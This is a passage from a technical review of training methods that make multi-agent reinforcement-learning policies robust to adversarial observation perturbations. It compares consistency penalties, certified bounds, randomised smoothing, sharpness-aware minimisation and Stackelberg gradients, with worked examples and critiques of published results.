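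KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Σₐ π(a|o) g_a g_aᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix of the policy with respect to the observation. It is large in directions where a small change in the observation substantially changes the action probabilities. Under an l2 budget, the worst-case penalty is ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue of F, so it limits sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. With random noise, the expected penalty averages sensitivity over directions. If the entries of δ are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, each has variance ε²/3, and the expected penalty is ε²/6 times the trace of F, the sum of its eigenvalues.

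For the two-action policy at p = 0.5, F = 0.25wwᵀ, where w = (3, 4) has Euclidean norm 5 and L1 norm 7. With ε = 0.1, the penalties differ as follows.

| Perturbation | Formula | Approximate penalty | Exact penalty | Change in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst within l2 budget | ½ × 0.1² × 0.25 × 5² | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.12 |
| Worst within l∞ budget | ½ × 0.1² × 0.25 × 7² | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.17 |
| Uniform noise in each entry | 0.1² × 0.25 × 5² / 6 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.07 (typical) |

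For the same ε, the worst l∞ perturbation produces about six times the average penalty from uniform noise. This ratio grows with the number of entries in the observation. For a two-action policy that weights all m entries equally, it is 3m, or 225 when m = 75.

The approximation also explains why the search needs a random start. The gradient of ½δᵀFδ with respect to δ is Fδ, which is zero at δ = 0, so a gradient search that begins at the clean observation never moves. The training log then shows a penalty of zero however fragile the policy is. Zhang and colleagues point this out and offer two solvers, gradient steps with added random noise and convex relaxation. A random starting point also solves the problem. From there, Fδ gives the most weight to the most sensitive directions, and repeated steps under an l2 budget converge on the worst one. The ranking penalty for Q-values has a nonzero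 gradient at the clean observation, so its search can start there.

Under an l∞ budget with more than two actions, the search may stop at a corner of the allowed box that is not the worst one. More steps will not find a worse corner, but another random start may.

The search must also use the attacker's actual set of perturbations, or the policy will use capacity to resist attacks that cannot happen. The features in Ahmed's grid world are 0 or 1, and the attack keeps every altered value between those limits, so a 0 can only rise and a 1 can only fall. If the two-action policy receives (0, 1), and a constant added to z keeps p at 0.5, the attacker can raise the first entry or lower the second. These changes move z in opposite directions, so the best attack changes only the second entry. The largest penalty is then 0.02, instead of 0.061 without the limits.

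### Random noise instead of a search

A random-noise consistency penalty uses a random perturbation instead of searching for the worst one. Ahmed samples each entry of δ uniformly between −ε_s and ε_s and penalises the KL divergence from the fixed clean output to the output at o + δ. One sample per observation adds one forward pass and its share of the backward pass. Bukharin and colleagues use a Gaussian version as a baseline for their worst-case penalty. Random sampling avoids the problem of the zero gradient at δ = 0, and there is no inner search that could fail.

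The weakness of random perturbations is that most of each one falls in directions that barely change the policy. With five actions, F has at most four directions in which the policy is sensitive, to this order of approximation. For an observation of 75 numbers, that leaves at least 71 directions with no effect at this order.

A larger λ can make up for the smaller average, but it cannot concentrate the penalty on the steepest direction. The trace falls by the same amount whether training takes one unit from the steepest direction or from a mild one. If the steepest direction carries information that the task needs, training will flatten the mild ones first and leave the steepest for an attacker to use. A worst-case search keeps penalising the steepest direction until another becomes steeper.

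Random noise is a sensible model of an ordinary sensor fault, and Ahmed uses it alongside the worst-case term, but a low random-noise penalty is weak evidence that the agents can withstand deliberate attacks.

### Penalties built on certified bounds

Some penalties replace the gradient search with convex relaxation, which gives guaranteed limits on the network's output. In the two-action example at p = 0.5, an l∞ budget of 0.1 keeps z between −0.7 and 0.7, and therefore p between 0.33 and 0.67. These limits are exact when the network has one layer.

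The bounds become looser as networks get deeper. If two hidden units always cancel, as in the pruning example, simple interval arithmetic still treats them as independent and reports a range of outputs around 0. More careful relaxations track such dependencies but take more computation. A loose bound makes the penalty flatten a policy that was already stable. Zhang and colleagues report that, with an efficient relaxation, computing the bound takes only a constant factor longer than evaluating the penalty. They also argue that minimising the bound is guaranteed to minimise the true penalty. This claim is too strong, because minimising the bound keeps the true penalty below it, but the bound can fall while the true penalty stays the same.

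The consistency penalties above treat a harmless change of action and a fatal one alike. RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues proposed in 2021, brings in the consequences by evaluating the ordinary training loss at the worst certified probabilities. PPO uses the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the sampled action. In the form that Andam and colleagues give for PPO, RADIAL replaces this with

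r_wc = π_wc(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

where π_wc is the lowest certified probability of the action if its advantage A is positive or zero, and the highest if A is negative. The penalty is the average of −min(r_wc A, clip(r_wc)A), where the clip keeps the ratio close to 1, as in PPO.

Suppose the old policy also had p = 0.5 in the example, and the sampled action had an advantage of 1. The action's probability may fall to 0.33, so r_wc is 0.66 and the loss rises from −1 to −0.66. With an advantage of 0.01, the rise would be a hundred times smaller, so training gives more weight to decisions where the action matters.

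RADIAL can be too pessimistic. With several actions, the worst probability of each may require a different perturbation, and no single attack can produce them all. It also judges only the current action. Andam and colleagues show what this leaves out by proving, for a single agent, that

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ −E[A(s, a)]/(1−γ) + α_A E[D_TV(π, π_wc)]

where α_A = 2γ max|A|/(1−γ)². Both averages are over states that the unattacked policy visits, and the actions in the first come from the attacked policy. The first term is the RADIAL penalty without clipping, divided by 1−γ. The second covers the harm from being led into different states, and it is the SA-PPO penalty in its total variation form. The theorem gives a good reason to use the two together.

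WocaR-RL, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes account of the future directly. It trains a worst-case action value:

Q_wc(s, a) = E[ reward + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′) ]

A_adv(s′) is the set of actions that an attacker could induce at the next state s′. The policy loss is the PPO loss with Q_wc in place of the advantage. If a short route runs beside a cliff, where one wrong step is fatal, Q_wc for that route is low and the policy learns to take a detour. The method needs no additional episodes under attack.

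WocaR-RL does not directly make the policy less sensitive, however. In Andam and colleagues' single-agent tests, a simulated running robot trained with it alone earned 5,666 without an attack and −89 under the strongest one. They offer a bound to explain why it needs the SA-PPO penalty:

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ −E[A_wc(s, a)]/(1−γ) + 2α E[D_TV(π, π_wc)]

Here A_wc is the advantage calculated from Q_wc, and α is the constant from their corrected SA-PPO bound. The inequality is true but adds nothing to that bound. By a standard identity, E[A_wc]/(1−γ) equals the gap on the left, so the gap is at most minus itself plus twice the SA-PPO bound, which rearranges to the SA-PPO bound itself.

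Another theorem in the same paper gives a better justification. It shows that an update improves the return under attack if the new policy chooses actions with a high enough A_wc, its outputs on clean and attacked observations stay close, and the update is small. WocaR-RL trains the policy to choose such actions, and the SA-PPO penalty keeps the outputs close.

Training times are similar for small networks with two 64-unit layers. Andam and colleagues trained agents for two million steps in 2.2 hours with the SA-PPO penalty, 2.4 with RADIAL and 2.5 with WocaR-RL, all using convex relaxation.

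### A margin under Gaussian noise

Randomised smoothing obtains a certificate without analysing the network's layers. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the observation many times and takes the action that the policy prefers most often. Let p be the probability that noise leaves the top action on top. Shifting the centre of the noise by δ can reduce that probability, but never below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half, so the action keeps its majority, as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than

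R(o) = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here R(o) is a radius to increase, not a penalty. With σ = 0.1, R(o) is 0.13 when p = 0.9 and 0.23 when p = 0.99. For the two-action policy, R(o) equals |z|/5, the exact Euclidean distance to the point where the preferred action changes. Multiplying the weights by ten does not change this distance.

MACER, a method for image classifiers that Zhai and colleagues published in 2020, turns this radius into a training loss. Ahmed adapts it to PPO for a team of four:

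L_M = max(0, m − (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)])

In this formula, m is a target radius, and p_A and p_B are the shares of noisy copies on which the clean action and its strongest rival, respectively, rank first. The loss applies only where the clean action ranks first on more noisy copies than any other action. Ahmed excludes the other states because penalising them would destabilise training, but the policy is most fragile in those states.

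The formula as printed counts votes, and a tiny change in the weights almost never changes a count, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. An implementation has to average the action probabilities instead. Counted votes would also be too coarse, because Ahmed draws only four noisy copies per observation. A 3–1 vote gives a radius of 0.07, and a 4–0 vote gives an infinite one.

Averaging probabilities encourages the policy to become more certain. With σ = 0.1 and Ahmed's target of 0.2, a policy with two plausible actions must give the more likely one an average probability of about 98% under noise. That leaves little room for exploration, and Ahmed found that a large weight on this loss quickly made the policy almost deterministic. The loss requires a modest amount of computation, with four noisy copies of each observation and a separate gradient step but no inner search.

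MACER's certificate covers only the policy that votes over noisy copies of an observation, not the one that acts on a single observation. It is also an l2 guarantee, so for an observation with 75 entries, a radius of 0.2 covers an l∞ budget of only 0.2/√75, or about 0.023. Against an l∞ attack of 0.2, MACER can at best encourage wider margins.

### Matching the penalty to the team

The choice of penalty depends first on how the agents act. For a QMIX team that always takes the top-ranked action, the ranking penalty on Q-values is the natural candidate because it ignores changes that cannot alter an action. For agents that sample from a few discrete actions, the worst-case KL divergence is most closely linked to the theory and already has a multi-agent form. For continuous actions, the distance between mean actions is the better measure, scaled by a fixed spread if the action components have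 different units.

The size of the perturbation budget ε determines whether a linear approximation of the loss is accurate enough. A defender can check this by comparing ε‖∇ₒℓ‖₁ with the actual rise in loss under a multi-step attack on a few hundred observations. If the two agree, the input-gradient penalty, preferably applied to the margin between actions, captures most of the rise in loss that a search for the worst perturbation would find. If the attack raises the loss much more, the gradient at the clean observation is a poor guide, and the search justifies its extra computation. The comparison needs repeating during training, since the network can become flat at the points where the penalty is computed without becoming flat around them.

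A search adds little to total time when the simulator is the bottleneck. Certified bounds suit small networks and small budgets. They are harder to keep tight for agents with memory, because the uncertainty in one step's output carries over into the next. When even a short search is too slow, random noise is a faster fallback, with performance under attack checked separately.

RADIAL and WocaR-RL are attractive when a few decisions account for most of the risk, but the evidence for them here comes from single agents. The value estimates they need are harder to obtain in a team that shares one reward. A robot may correctly step aside just as a teammate causes a collision, and its action then receives a negative advantage. RADIAL would lower the probability of that correct action for all observations within the perturbation budget.

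## Flattening the loss in the network's weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) makes the training loss insensitive to small changes in the network's weights, rather than in the observation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner et al., 2020) introduced it to improve how image classifiers perform on images outside the training set. Researchers have since applied it to reinforcement learning, and some present it as a way to make policies robust. The case for using SAM against attacks on observations is weak, though it may be useful alongside a penalty on the network's sensitivity to observations.

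### The two-pass update

SAM minimises the worst loss within a small ball of weights around the current ones:

min over θ of [ max over ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(θ + e) ]

Here e is a change to the whole weight vector and ρ is the radius of the ball. To first order, the worst change points along the gradient, so e\* = ρ∇L/‖∇L‖₂ and the objective becomes

L(θ) + ρ‖∇L‖₂

This has the same form as an input-gradient penalty, but the gradient is over the weights and ρ takes the place of λ.

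Each update makes two passes over the same batch. The first computes ∇L and moves the weights temporarily to θ + e\*. The second computes the gradient there, and the optimiser applies that gradient to the original weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + e\*)

where η is the learning rate. No second derivatives are necessary. The gradient at the shifted weights is approximately ∇L + ρH∇L/‖∇L‖₂, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the weights, and the added term is the gradient of ρ‖∇L‖₂.

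Each SAM update takes two backward passes instead of one. Foret and colleagues therefore gave ordinary training up to twice as many epochs, and SAM still reduced the error of one network on the CIFAR-10 image set from 2.2% to 1.6%. They recommend ρ = 0.05 as a default. However, *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that, even in convex problems, SAM can converge to a sharp minimum when a flat one exists.

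### An observation error as a weight error

There is a real connection between the two kinds of flatness. If the first layer multiplies the observation by a matrix W, then

W(o + δ) = (W + ΔW)o, with ΔW = Wδoᵀ/‖o‖²

because oᵀo = ‖o‖². The later layers receive the same numbers either way, so any attack on a nonzero observation is equivalent to a change in the first layer's weights. The smallest such change is this ΔW, whose size is ‖Wδ‖/‖o‖.

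A similar relation holds for gradients. Let g be the gradient of one observation's loss ℓ with respect to the first layer's output. The gradient over W is goᵀ, which has length ‖g‖‖o‖. The gradient over the observation is Wᵀg, which has length at most ‖W‖‖g‖, where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. Therefore

‖∇ₒℓ‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖o‖) · ‖∇_Wℓ‖

For a single observation, a small weight gradient limits the first-order effect of an attack, unless the first layer's weights are large or the observation is small in magnitude.

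The equivalent weight change may be much larger than SAM's ball. Suppose 20 of the 75 features in one of Ahmed's path-finding observations are 1 and the rest are 0, so ‖o‖ is about 4.5. With an l∞ budget of 0.2, ‖δ‖ can reach 1.7 and ‖ΔW‖ can reach 0.39‖W‖. If ‖W‖ = 1, that is nearly eight times the default ρ, which limits the combined change across all layers.

The main problem is that ΔW depends on both o and δ, and a larger ρ would not fix this. An attacker can induce a different weight change for every observation, whereas SAM guards against one change shared by the whole batch. For example, if the loss gradients of 64 observations all have length G and are mutually perpendicular, their average has length G/8. A shared weight change of length ρ can then raise the average loss by ρG/8, while a separate change of length ρ for each observation can raise it by ρG.

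The individual gradients may also cancel completely. At a minimum of the average loss, they average to zero even if they are large, and SAM then responds only to curvature. Computing a separate weight change for each small group of observations reduces this cancellation. Foret and colleagues did this by giving each processor its own part of the batch, and report that it made SAM work better. Groups of one would give every observation its own weight change, but would lose most of the speed of processing a batch together.

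A Euclidean ball of weights has another flaw, because two networks can compute the same function but differ in flatness. The function a · max(0, wo) is the same for a = w = 1 as for a = 10 and w = 0.1. At o = 1, the gradient of its output over the two weights has length 1.4 in the first case and 10 in the second. An attacker who changes only o would have the same effect on both networks. *SHAPO* (2026), a paper on safe exploration in reinforcement learning, describes an alternative that limits the average KL divergence between the old and new outputs. Rescaling the weights as in the example does not affect that limit, but the same change in weights still applies to every observation.

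### What happens to image classifiers under attack

The most direct evidence comes from supervised learning. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, argue that SAM makes a classifier robust because a linear layer turns both input errors and weight errors into shifts in its output. Their formula for SAM puts the maximum inside the average over examples, so each image gets its own worst-case weight change. The standard algorithm doesn't do this, which removes much of the duality.

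They also analyse a linear classifier with one reliable feature and many weak ones that an attacker can reverse. Adversarial training with budget ε multiplies the relative weight on the reliable feature by η/(η − ε), where η here is the average strength of a weak feature. SAM with radius ε multiplies it by only about 1 + 2ε²/3. With η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, adversarial training doubles the relative weight and SAM raises it by 0.7%. The two values of ε are not directly comparable, because one limits changes to the inputs and the other limits changes to the weights. Even so, the analysis gives little reason to expect strong protection from flattening the loss in a small region around the weights.

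Experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, are more favourable to SAM. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with an l2 budget of 32/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SGD) | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial, l2 budget 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
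| Adversarial, l2 budget 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM more than doubled accuracy under attack and slightly improved clean accuracy. Zhang, He and colleagues suggest using it instead of adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more, and emphasise how much accuracy adversarial training loses. But adversarial training with the smaller budget lost only 2.2 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training, and its accuracy under attack was nearly twice that of the best SAM model. The attack was also mild, with an l2 length of only 0.13 across an image of 3,072 numbers.

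### Flat rewards and disturbed robots

For reinforcement learning, the main claim comes from Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a single-agent paper from the ICLR conference. They call a policy's reward flat if the expected return stays the same under every weight change of size up to E. Their proposition states that such a policy also keeps its return when something shifts its actions by up to Δ\*, where

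Δ\* ≤ ‖J‖E + O(E²)

and J is the derivative of the policy's mean action with respect to its weights.

The policy in the proof draws actions from a normal distribution with fixed spread. A weight change e shifts the mean action by about Je, and flatness means that this shift does not change the return. The proof's conclusion that no action shift of that size changes the return does not follow from this. Flatness covers only shifts caused by a weight change that stays fixed for the whole episode, but the definition of action robustness allows a different shift at every step.

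Suppose a policy has one weight θ, its mean action is always θ, and the reward is minus the squared difference between consecutive actions. Changing θ shifts all the actions equally and leaves the return the same, so the reward is flat in θ. A disturbance that alternately adds Δ to the actions and subtracts it lowers the expected reward by 4Δ² per step. The inequality is also an upper limit on Δ\*, so it would hold even if the policy tolerated no disturbance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the proposition with more explicit assumptions but keeps an upper limit of the same form.

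The experiments are more persuasive. Lee and Yoon trained three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with PPO and with a SAM version of PPO, using five random seeds each. They added Gaussian noise to the actions, made the torso heavier, or reduced the friction with the ground. In a separate test, they added noise to the rewards during training and evaluated the trained policies without it. Each cell below gives the average return without the disturbance, then with it.

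| Disturbance | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise, standard deviation 0.2 | PPO | 4,758 → 1,469 | 3,217 → 1,467 | 4,883 → 607 |
| | SAM+PPO | 6,523 → 4,949 | 3,766 → 2,312 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| Torso mass × 1.2 | PPO | 4,837 → 3,865 | 3,215 → 1,556 | 4,957 → 782 |
| | SAM+PPO | 6,562 → 6,210 | 3,499 → 3,508 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
| Friction × 0.88 | PPO | 4,723 → 4,774 | 3,075 → 1,580 | 4,996 → 4,756 |
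| | SAM+PPO | 6,562 → 6,539 | 3,500 → 2,728 | 5,073 → 5,134 |
| Reward noise in training, standard deviation 0.1 | PPO | 4,820 → 3,688 | 3,150 → 2,945 | 4,780 → 2,204 |
| | SAM+PPO | 6,530 → 5,990 | 3,505 → 3,377 | 5,120 → 4,226 |

SAM+PPO's higher starting returns do not fully explain its advantage. Under action noise on HalfCheetah, it kept 76% of its return, compared with 31% for PPO. It also outperformed RARL, which trains the agent against an adversary that disturbs the environment, in the first three tests. On CartPole and LunarLander, two tasks with discrete actions, SAM roughly halved the return lost to random noise in the policy's outputs.

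It is less certain that flatness caused the gains. SAM reduced the largest curvature of the reward surface by a factor of 55 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper the curvature fell only from 131 to 81, yet the return with a heavier torso more than doubled.

The reporting also has problems. A second set of experiments uses TRPO, another policy-gradient method, but the mass and friction results for plain TRPO are identical to those printed for plain PPO, so they cannot count as independent confirmation. The paper names both 0.01 and 0.05 as the best ρ, yet reports that training on Hopper became unstable at 0.05. SAM's extra computation was modest, with Hopper taking 590 seconds to reach a return of 3,000, compared with 547 without SAM.

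None of these tests perturbed the agent's observations, randomly or adversarially, so they do not show whether SAM would help against an observation attack.

### Sharpness-aware training with several agents

*Task-Specific Sharpness-Aware O-RAN Resource Management using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lotfi, Rajoli and Afghah, 2025) applies SAM to six agents that share out radio capacity in a simulated mobile network. Each agent controls one part of the network, and a central critic learns from all their experience. The critic always uses SAM, but an agent's policy uses it only when the variance of that agent's temporal-difference error (the mismatch between successive value estimates) exceeds a threshold. The radius ρ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01 during training.

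The network serves three types of traffic: mobile broadband, large numbers of connected devices, and communications that need very short delays. The full method scored 23.7%, 11.2% and 42.1% on service quality for these types, compared with 13.9%, 5.9% and 25.1% without SAM. A fixed ρ reduced the full method's scores to 18.4%, 7.7% and 32.1%. The paper describes these percentages both as satisfaction levels and as gains over a single central agent, so it is unclear what they measure.

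Lotfi and colleagues use "robustness" to mean coping with changing traffic and unstable learning. They did not test perturbed observations, and their design would be poorly suited to defending against them. The critic does not choose actions after training, so flattening its loss does not directly constrain any policy. The method also does not flatten the loss for policies with steady value estimates, so an attacker could target one of those.

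A short search of preprints found no other study that used SAM to train a team, and none that tested such a team against adversarial observations. The search may have missed studies of explicit weight-gradient penalties in teams. Other recent work addresses different threats. For example, *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) concerns corrupted training data, which damages the policy before deployment.

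### Combining the two kinds of flatness

SAM is a reasonable addition when a team also faces noisy motors, changed loads or unreliable rewards. It may also help against observation attacks when actions are continuous. If an attack can move the policy's action by at most Lε, and the task tolerates action errors of up to Δ at every step, the attack does no harm when Lε ≤ Δ. An observation-side penalty reduces L, and SAM may increase Δ by leading the policy to safer behaviour. In a navigation task from Lee and Yoon, the ordinary agent took the shortest path between two obstacles, while the SAM agent stayed farther from them. This argument applies much less to robots on a grid, where a wrong action is a whole step in the wrong direction.

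The flattening should cover the loss under attack, because *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) warns that flatness of the clean loss "cannot be expected to correlate with robustness". The SAM update should therefore apply to the whole training loss, including the smoothness penalty R. Its second pass can reuse the perturbed observations that the inner maximisation found in the first.

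Experience with image classifiers suggests that the gain will be small. Zhang, He and colleagues tested adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs both inputs and weights, on CIFAR-10. In their l∞ tests, it raised accuracy under attack from 79.5% to 80.1% but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. In their l2 tests, it raised accuracy under attack from 84.8% to 86.3% and clean accuracy by half a point.

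SAM alone cannot replace the penalty R, because it never evaluates the policy at a perturbed observation. SAM's radius ρ has no fixed relation to the attacker's budget ε, so even a very flat loss does not establish how far an attack within that budget can move the policy's actions.

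## Adding the penalty to multi-agent training

When a team trains with a central critic, a smoothness penalty goes into the loss of the policy networks, or actors, and leaves the simulator and the critic unchanged. The agents play on clean observations, and each update perturbs only stored copies of them:

```
repeat:
    play T steps on clean observations
    store the state, all observations, all actions and the reward
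    fit the critic and compute advantages from the stored steps

    for each minibatch:
        choose the (agent, step) pairs to perturb
        for each chosen pair, in one batch:
            δ ← small random vector inside the budget
            repeat K times:
                δ ← Π( δ + η ∇δ D(π(o + δ), π(o)) )
        R ← average of D(π(o + δ), π(o)) over the chosen pairs
        loss ← L_RL on the clean minibatch + λR
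        take one optimiser step on the actor weights
```

D is the chosen measure of difference between outputs, η is the step size of the search, and Π projects δ back into the budget. The policy's weights stay fixed during the search, and δ stays fixed in the last line. The penalty only compares outputs, so it needs no extra simulator steps.

The penalty belongs on the network that chooses actions after training. Bukharin and colleagues apply it to the local policies in MADDPG and COMA, two actor-critic methods with centralised critics, and to the agents' individual Q-functions in QCOMBO, a Q-learning method for traffic lights.

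Methods that learn from a replay buffer reuse old episodes, so the search for the worst perturbation should run again at every update. A perturbation saved when the episode was played was the worst one for weights that have since changed. The buffer holds 5,000 episodes in the QMIX experiments in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026).

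For policies with memory, the designer must also decide whether to perturb earlier observations. Perturbing only the current observation, with a clean memory, misses attacks that build up over several steps. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026), which concerns uncertain environments rather than attacked observations, trains recurrent agents on short stretches of an episode and uses eight steps to warm up the memory. A penalty could use the same stretches and perturb the warm-up steps too, though this would lengthen the backward pass.

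### Whose observations to perturb

In the loop above, each agent's penalty depends only on its own observation and policy, so it is the same whether or not the other agents' observations are also perturbed. A defender can compute the penalty for the whole team, or for a random sample of agent-step pairs to save computation. Random sampling adds noise to the gradient but does not change its average.

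The penalty should leave out some agents. For example, a dead StarCraft unit has only one available action, so its penalty carries no information. In games with opponents, Bukharin and colleagues apply the penalty only to the cooperating agents.

The number of perturbed agents matters much more when the agents act on perturbed observations during play, because their errors then combine. Guo and colleagues perturb all agents at every step, while Lee and colleagues' gradient-attack baseline perturbs one randomly chosen agent per step. Lee and colleagues' own method hides parts of the observations and alters the actions of a group of agents. They found that too large a group stopped the team from learning a robust policy. The best maximum group size was one on 2s3z, where the team has five units, while training on a map with eight allied units remained stable up to a maximum of four.

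A third option is to give more weight in the penalty to the agents whose errors do the most damage. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) selects such critical agents when it tests teams. These agents may change as the team learns, so a defender would need to update the selection regularly.

### Shared and separate policies

Agent n's penalty affects only agent n's weights if each agent has its own network, but if the agents share a network, every agent's penalty affects the same weights. Making the shared network less sensitive to a feature for one role then also makes it less sensitive for similar inputs in other roles. This can be a problem when roles need different sensitivity, since a scout may need to react sharply to a distant enemy that a healer can ignore. Logging the penalty for each role shows whether one role dominates the average.

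If the observation includes the agent's index, the search for the most damaging perturbation must leave that index unchanged. Otherwise, the search may shift agent 2's index towards agent 3's, which a sensor attack cannot do, and training would then penalise the network for producing different outputs for different agents.

### What the critic receives

A central critic that takes the true state as input should normally still receive it without added noise. The critic is not used at execution, so the attacker cannot perturb its input. Adding noise to that input would also blur real differences in value, such as the difference between a safe position and a collision one cell away.

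Attacking observations during play changes what the critic learns, even if the critic's own input stays clean, because the returns then include the harm the attack causes. The other agents also practise responding to a teammate's mistakes. A penalty on clean episodes has neither effect. However, training under attack may give the team too little practice on clean observations.

Ahmed takes a middle course by replacing a fraction of each minibatch with perturbed observations and computing the PPO loss, entropy bonus and value loss on them. In PPO's ratio of new to old action probabilities, Ahmed evaluates both at the perturbed observation. If the old policy chose the action after receiving the clean observation, this ratio no longer corrects for how the action was sampled. Suppose an action had a probability of 90% on the clean observation and 10% on the perturbed one. To estimate the attacked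 policy's return, its weight should start at 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, but Ahmed's ratio starts at 1. The update therefore teaches the policy to repeat, on the perturbed observation, whatever worked on the clean one. This is useful but does not directly maximise the return under attack.

### Why the penalty destabilises a team

Each agent learns from episodes in which its teammates used their old policies, and by the time it has adapted to those policies, the teammates have changed too. For example, a robot may learn to wait at a junction because its teammate always goes first, while the teammate also learns to wait.

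The penalty adds another source of change during training. Suppose a robot's speed is w₁ times one feature of its observation and its steering is w₂ times another. With an l2 perturbation budget of ε, the largest squared change in its action is ε² times the larger of w₁² and w₂². If w₁ is slightly larger in magnitude, the worst perturbation changes only the speed feature, and the penalty's gradient acts only on w₁. One update can make w₂ the larger weight, and the next gradient then acts only on w₂. The robot's teammates have to adapt to each change.

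Bukharin and colleagues found that training with several ascent steps and an ordinary gradient update improved robustness but could be quite unstable. They suggest that abrupt changes in the penalty amplify the instability caused by agents learning simultaneously. This is plausible, but they do not test it separately.

### The Stackelberg gradient

Their remedy comes from *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which developed it for language models. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first, anticipating how a follower will respond. Here the leader is the policy and the follower is the search for a perturbation.

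Write the penalty for one observation as R(θ, δ), where θ stands for the policy's weights. Each ascent step uses the network's gradient, so the perturbation after K steps, δᴷ, depends on θ. The full derivative of the penalty is

dR/dθ = ∂R/∂θ + (dδᴷ/dθ)ᵀ ∂R/∂δᴷ

Ordinary training uses only ∂R/∂θ, which treats the perturbation as fixed. The other term measures how changing the weights would affect the penalty by changing the perturbation.

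For example, let a policy output w × o, and let D be the squared difference between outputs, so that R = (wδ)². Take w = 2, a starting perturbation of 0.01, a step size of 0.1 and K = 1. The ascent step gives

δ¹ = δ⁰(1 + 2ηw²) = 0.018

With δ¹ fixed, the derivative of R with respect to w is 2w(δ¹)², or 0.0013. But a larger w also lengthens the ascent step, by 4ηwδ⁰ = 0.008 per unit of w. This adds 2w²δ¹ × 0.008, or about 0.0012, so the full gradient is nearly twice the gradient with δ¹ fixed.

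The extra term can also be zero. If the budget in this example were 0.015, the projection would set δ¹ to 0.015, and a small change in w would not move it. More generally, the extra term is zero at the exact worst perturbation, because no small allowed movement of δ can raise R to first order there. This follows from Danskin's theorem if the worst perturbation is unique. The Stackelberg gradient therefore matters only because the search stops early. Its advantage over the ordinary gradient is that it is the true gradient of the penalty that a K-step search produces.

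Using the usual l∞ attack removes the term by accident. That attack uses only the signs of the gradient, which a small change in the weights almost never alters, so dδᴷ/dθ is zero almost everywhere. The method needs attack steps that use the gradient itself, and Bukharin and colleagues bound their perturbations with the l2 norm. Their printed update omits the projection that keeps the perturbation within the budget, but the version in Zuo and colleagues includes it.

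### Computing the extra term

The matrix dδᴷ/dθ has one row for every entry of the observation and one column for every weight, so an implementation should never build it. Only its product with a vector is necessary. Without projection, the calculation starts from v = ∂R/∂δᴷ and works backwards through the ascent steps. For k = K, K−1, …, 1, with second derivatives evaluated at δᵏ⁻¹, it does two things:

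1. It adds η(∂²D/∂θ∂δ)v to the weight gradient.
2. It replaces v with v + η(∂²D/∂δ²)v.

The calculation ends at δ⁰, which is random and does not depend on the weights. If a step reached the edge of the budget, v must first be multiplied by the derivative of the projection.

The program computes both products by finite differences. It computes the gradient of D at δᵏ⁻¹ + hv and at δᵏ⁻¹ − hv for a small h, subtracts the second from the first, and divides by 2h. The weight components of the result give the first product, and the δ components give the second. This takes two backward passes, plus work proportional to the size of the observation.

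Both papers describe the added computation as insignificant, but a search with K steps needs K such calculations. Five steps add about ten backward passes. For 50 episodes of a navigation task with three agents, Bukharin and colleagues report 1.127 seconds for plain MADDPG, 1.829 for ERNIE and 3.250 for M3DDPG, which trains agents against the worst actions of their teammates. ERNIE took 62% longer than plain MADDPG, but the comparison does not separate the time added by the search from the time added by the Stackelberg term.

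Zuo and colleagues found that K = 1 or 2 was enough, but they were trying to improve results on clean text and kept K small to avoid strong perturbations. A defence against deliberate attacks may need a longer search. With the extra term, their language models fit the training data better, and results held up as the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.5, while results with an ordinary penalty declined. In ERNIE's traffic-light tests with COMA, the term improved reward on clean observations but not on noisy ones.

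In the one-weight example, the extra term has much the same effect as a larger penalty weight λ. A fair comparison of the two gradients therefore requires tuning λ separately for each.

### When teammates choose other actions

ERNIE has a separate penalty for teammates who behave unexpectedly, which applies to the joint Q-function. Bukharin and colleagues use K for the number of agents whose actions may change, as well as for the number of ascent steps. Calling the number of agents C avoids confusion:

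R_A = max over **a**′ that differs from **a** for at most C agents of [Q(s, **a**) − Q(s, **a**′)]²

Here **a** is the team's joint action. Q has no gradient with respect to discrete actions, so the method tries every action of every agent and keeps the single change that alters Q most. It repeats this C times, keeping the earlier changes. For eight agents with 14 actions each and C = 2, this takes 224 evaluations of Q, compared with more than 4,800 to try every combination of up to two changes.

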